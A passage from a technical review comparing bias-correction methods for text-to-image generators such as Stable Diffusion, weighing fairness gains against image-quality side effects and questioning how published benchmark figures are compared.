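EFA was best on every measure by a wide margin. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical background pixel error of about 2% of the full brightness range, compared with 14% for the learned vectors. Results for race were similar, with a deviation ratio of 0.04 and an FID of 0.13 on pictures without people. EFA reached a deviation ratio of 0.16 even for construction workers, whom the learned vectors barely balanced in Li and colleagues' own test.

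The table's comparison is unfair to Concept Algebra, which aims there for a neutral "person" instead of a specific gender. When Park and colleagues gave it "female person" and "male person" as targets, its deviation ratio fell to 0.02, lower than EFA's. But its background PSNR fell to 19.2 and its FID on pictures without people rose to 3.64. EFA's advantage is therefore how little else it changes, since choosing a gender at random can already balance the people.

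Both parts of the training helped protect the background. Removing the penalty in the first situation lowered the PSNR to 27.8. Removing the outlines lowered it to 29.3 but slightly improved the deviation ratio, to 0.04. Both versions still preserved the background better than any competing method, perhaps because cross-attention already connects a word like "male" mainly with the face and body.

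A version of EFA that balances gender, race and age adds modestly to the model's size (9.4%) and to the time it takes to draw an image (0.29 seconds on top of 3.69). A harder problem is that EFA needs to recognise a face to change it, and it had trouble finding the right area in crowded scenes where Stable Diffusion draws blurred faces. The main test would not reveal this weakness, because it used only random seeds for which the original model drew a detectable face.

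### Pictures that no longer show a nurse

A method can also damage the depiction of the person it is supposed to change, so that a prompt for a nurse no longer produces a recognisable nurse. Mansi and colleagues argue that this happens when a method edits only one part of the generator. The denoiser was trained on the text encoder's vectors in their original positions, so it may not process "nurse" correctly if an edit moves that vector. If an edit changes only the denoiser, the text encoder still sends it vectors with the old biases, which no longer fit the edited denoiser.

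The CO-ALIGN method edits both parts of the model towards the same arrangement of concepts. It describes each part with a concept graph, a table of how closely each concept is related to every other. In these graphs, gender bias is an asymmetry, such as "nurse" being closer to "female" than to "male".

Mansi and colleagues compute the text encoder's graph by encoding each concept as a vector and taking the cosine similarity between every pair. The denoiser has no single vector for a concept, so they generate a picture of the concept and measure how sensitive the picture's CLIP score is to each attention head, a small unit inside a cross-attention layer. They keep the heads whose sensitivity is more than two standard deviations above the average. Two concepts are close in the denoiser's graph if they depend on the same heads.

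Training then changes the order of the similarities. For each concept, the program ranks the others by closeness and compares the ranking with a target. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training nothing to follow, so CO-ALIGN replaces them with a smooth version:

rank of j = (1 + Σ_k σ((A_ik − A_ij)/τ)) / n

Here A_ij is the similarity between concepts i and j, n is the number of concepts, τ is 0.05, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If "nurse" has a similarity of 0.60 to "female" and 0.50 to "male", the value for "female" ranking ahead of "male" is σ(2) = 0.88. When the two similarities are equal, the value is 0.5. A further penalty keeps the representations of selected concepts close to their starting values.

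Mansi and colleagues align the text encoder first, which takes about five minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and then the denoiser, which takes three hours. In their examples, aligning only the text encoder produces incoherent images, and then aligning the denoiser makes them recognisable again.

The CO-ALIGN paper compares its method with earlier ones on four tasks, using real portraits as the reference for FID. The discrepancies for most of the earlier methods are the same as those Shi and colleagues published.

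| Method | Gender discrepancy | Gender FID | Race discrepancy | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.564 | 120.1 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 161.5 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| Batch guidance | 0.222 | 151.7 | 0.544 | 126.9 |
| Learned vectors | 0.305 | 129.4 | 0.175 | 128.3 |
| UCE | 0.412 | 132.6 | 0.207 | 110.9 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 112.8 | 0.401 | 119.9 |
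| CO-ALIGN | 0.032 | 98.9 | 0.043 | 101.5 |

CO-ALIGN has the lowest FID for both attributes and the lowest discrepancy for gender. For age, its discrepancy of 0.054 is slightly worse than DiffLens's 0.049. The headline 30% improvement in fairness is its gain over DiffLens on gender alone. Its FID may be better partly because its images show a mix of people closer to the mix in the portraits.

The other headline figure is an 88% reduction in incoherent output, but Mansi and colleagues give two baselines for it. In the abstract, they list it among improvements over the best earlier methods, while in the results section they call it a reduction "over the base model". They also write in the results section that CO-ALIGN's average FID is 11.4 below the base model's, but the averages in their table are 99.3 and 120.1, a difference of 20.8. The 11.4 figure is the gap between CO-ALIGN and DiffLens,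 which averages 110.6. "Base model" is therefore a mistake in the sentence about FID, and it may also be one in the sentence about incoherence.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how common the problem was, since a fall from 25% to 3% and a fall from 2.5% to 0.3% are both reductions of 88%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because LLaVA, which classified the pictures, might answer "none" for an obvious nurse whose gender is unclear.

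The explanation for incoherence is plausible but not proven. Mansi and colleagues found that four methods that edit only one part all traded fairness against coherence, but these methods also differ from CO-ALIGN in many other ways. EFA, which they didn't include, is a partial counterexample. It adds its module only to the denoiser, yet it barely changes pictures without people and preserves most of the content of pictures with people. This may be partly because it leaves the original word vectors and weights unchanged, so the two parts still fit together.

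Changing a concept graph can also move concepts that nobody chose to edit. In a separate experiment on removing sexual content, Mansi and colleagues pulled two concepts closer to "nudity". Several related concepts also became more similar to "nudity", by 0.15 to 0.22 in the denoiser. They used this effect deliberately, but they warn that anyone checking an edited model should also check a concept's neighbours. An edit to "nurse" could also move "midwife" or "carer".

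### The cost of balancing more attributes

Correcting gender bias alone often does little harm to image quality, but correcting race and age as well can do much more. With two clusters, SelfDebias, the unsupervised method of Korada and colleagues, had an FID of 70.52 (lower is better), slightly better than the unmodified model's 72.37. With enough clusters to cover race and age too, its FID rose to 87.08. Korada and colleagues report a similar increase for UCE and a smaller one for Parihar and colleagues' batch guidance.

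| Attribute | Batch guidance, FID | UCE, FID | SelfDebias, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 70.69 | 69.81 | 70.52 |
| Race | 75.52 | 83.84 | 87.08 |
| Age | 78.88 | 87.82 | 87.08 |
| All three together | – | 89.96 | 87.08 |

SelfDebias has the same FID in the last three rows because one set of clusters covers all the attributes. The number of attributes can't be the whole explanation, though, because UCE scored almost as badly when it corrected age alone as when it corrected all three. Making a face look decades older may require a larger change than making it look male.

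Making more adjustments per drawing step also degrades the pictures. When SelfDebias made five adjustments per step instead of one, the gender discrepancy fell only from 0.009 to 0.0087, but FID rose from 70.52 to 88.32. Korada and colleagues explain that each extra adjustment moves the picture further from what the model normally draws, so visible faults accumulate. Two adjustments raised FID only to 70.85 but weren't useful.

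Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they added together vectors against different kinds of harmful content. Each extra vector removed more of that content but lowered image quality, and a long combined vector made the picture match its prompt less closely. They settled on two of the seven vectors.

Other results show that the side effects depend on the method. In Park and colleagues' test on pictures without people, UCE's FID was 11.65 when it corrected gender, but only 6.57 when it corrected gender and race together. EFA's FID stayed below 0.6 even when it corrected gender, race and age. But EFA changed backgrounds more when it corrected more attributes. Its PSNR fell from 32.5 for gender to 25.6 for gender and race, which means the average squared error was about five times as large, and to 24.7 for all three.

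Fairness and image quality can improve together. *Debias Anything* (2026) presents a method that needs only two sentences to describe an attribute. On a generator of celebrity faces, adding a term that rewards diversity lowered both the discrepancy and the FID for gender and race. This makes sense when the reference pictures are diverse, because a generator that produces nearly the same face every time also has a poor FID.

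### One method, four scores

Even the direction of a side effect can depend on who measures it. The table shows results for UCE on gender from its developers and three later teams. The bias scores are converted to the average share of the more common gender so that they can be compared.

| Test | Prompts | Share before | Share after | Bias removed | Effect on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 35 occupations | 83% | 61% | 67% | – |
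| Park and colleagues | 36 occupations | 86% | 67% | 52% | FID of 11.65 from the original model, without people |
| Korada and colleagues | Faces | 72% | 52% | 91% | FID improves from 72.4 to 69.8 |
| Mansi and colleagues | Four occupations | 90% | 79% | 27% | FID worsens from 120.1 to 132.6 |

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. UCE adjusts its correction separately for each concept, so a single prompt for faces should be much easier to debias than dozens of occupations that interfere with one another. Mansi and colleagues tested only doctors, nurses, firefighters and receptionists, all of which are strongly skewed, while an average over 35 or 36 occupations includes several that need little correction.

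The first two tests in the table used CLIP labels to measure the result. UCE also uses CLIP to decide when an occupation is balanced, so it may look better in these tests than it is. Mansi and colleagues used FairFace instead.

Researchers who compare methods also have to choose settings for their rivals' methods. Park and colleagues ran the published code with the settings each method's developers recommend. This is reasonable, but it can disadvantage a method like UCE, whose strength depends on repeated tuning. Developers of a new method naturally spend more time tuning their own, usually for the test they plan to report.

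Many comparison figures come from earlier papers rather than new experiments. Korada and colleagues state that they took the competing methods' results for gender from an earlier paper, and *Debias Anything* takes its Stable Diffusion baselines from two others. Copying ensures that a competing method gets its published score, but it also repeats any mistake or poor setting in the original experiment. In Mansi and colleagues' table, the discrepancies for UCE have four decimal places and the others have three, which suggests that they ran UCE themselves and copied the rest. A number that appears in three papers may therefore come from only one experiment.

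Random variation is probably a smaller problem. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents a method for editing encoded prompts, repeated its comparison with ten random seeds. The scores varied modestly across seeds, and much less than they did between methods. However, using new seeds can't correct for differences in prompts, labels or settings.

How much Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning changes a picture seems to depend on what the picture shows. Its FID of 161.5 is one of the worst that Mansi and colleagues report, and *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* also concludes from high FID scores that fine-tuning reduces bias but lowers image quality. Yet in Park and colleagues' test of gender correction, the fine-tuning changed pictures without people less than any method except EFA. Both results can be correct if fine-tuning noticeably changes how people look but has little effect on other subjects,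 such as dogs and kitchens. In that case, the high FID would matter more to a company that generates portraits than to one that mostly generates other subjects.

Claims about the best compromise need the same care. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* makes this claim for its own steering method, which has a gender discrepancy of 0.087 and an FID of 122.1. In the same setting, DiffLens does better on both, with 0.046 and 112.8, so the claim must depend on another measure, such as how closely the images match the prompt.

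### Unequal damage

An average quality score can hide damage to one group's images. If a method leaves pictures of men unchanged but blurs pictures of women, the overall score falls only half as far as the score for women, and the numbers of men and women may still be equal. *LightFair* (2025) therefore measures image quality for each group as well as the mix of groups. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, some earlier methods made the mix more even but widened the quality gap between groups.

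This kind of damage is easy to overlook because debiasing often changes only some of the pictures. When most of the doctors the original model draws are men, a method has to alter many pictures to produce enough women but can leave most of the pictures of men unchanged. Any loss of quality then mainly affects the pictures of women, the group the method was meant to help. Comparing these pictures with those the original model draws for "a female doctor" would reveal the problem, while an average over all the doctors might not.

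### Mostly old generators

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which Li and colleagues, Park and colleagues, Korada and colleagues, and Mansi and colleagues all used. Using the same generator makes the results easier to compare, but the side effects may differ in newer ones. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, where text and image influence each other, a word that EFA adds could also change the representation of the prompt. Mansi and colleagues write that CO-ALIGN would need a new way to calculate the denoiser's graph for such models.

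Two studies from 2026 did measure quality on newer generators. *HoloFair* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On the study's own fairness index, the older model improved from 0.655 to 0.788 and the newer one from 0.521 to 0.677, so the newer model after training was only slightly fairer than the older one before training. Both models' pictures matched their prompts as well as before or slightly better. On the newer model, the method also had the best FID of those tested, 135.09.

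*FairFlow* steers FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 at only a few layers and for only part of the image generation process, to limit side effects. The researchers report that it preserved image quality and the match to the prompt, including for prompts unrelated to bias, and worked with complex scenes. They also argue that forcing the encoded prompt to be neutral can distort the requested subject or produce people whose gender or race is unclear. If that is right, methods that edit only the prompt's encoding could cause some of the same damage in transformers that they cause in older models.
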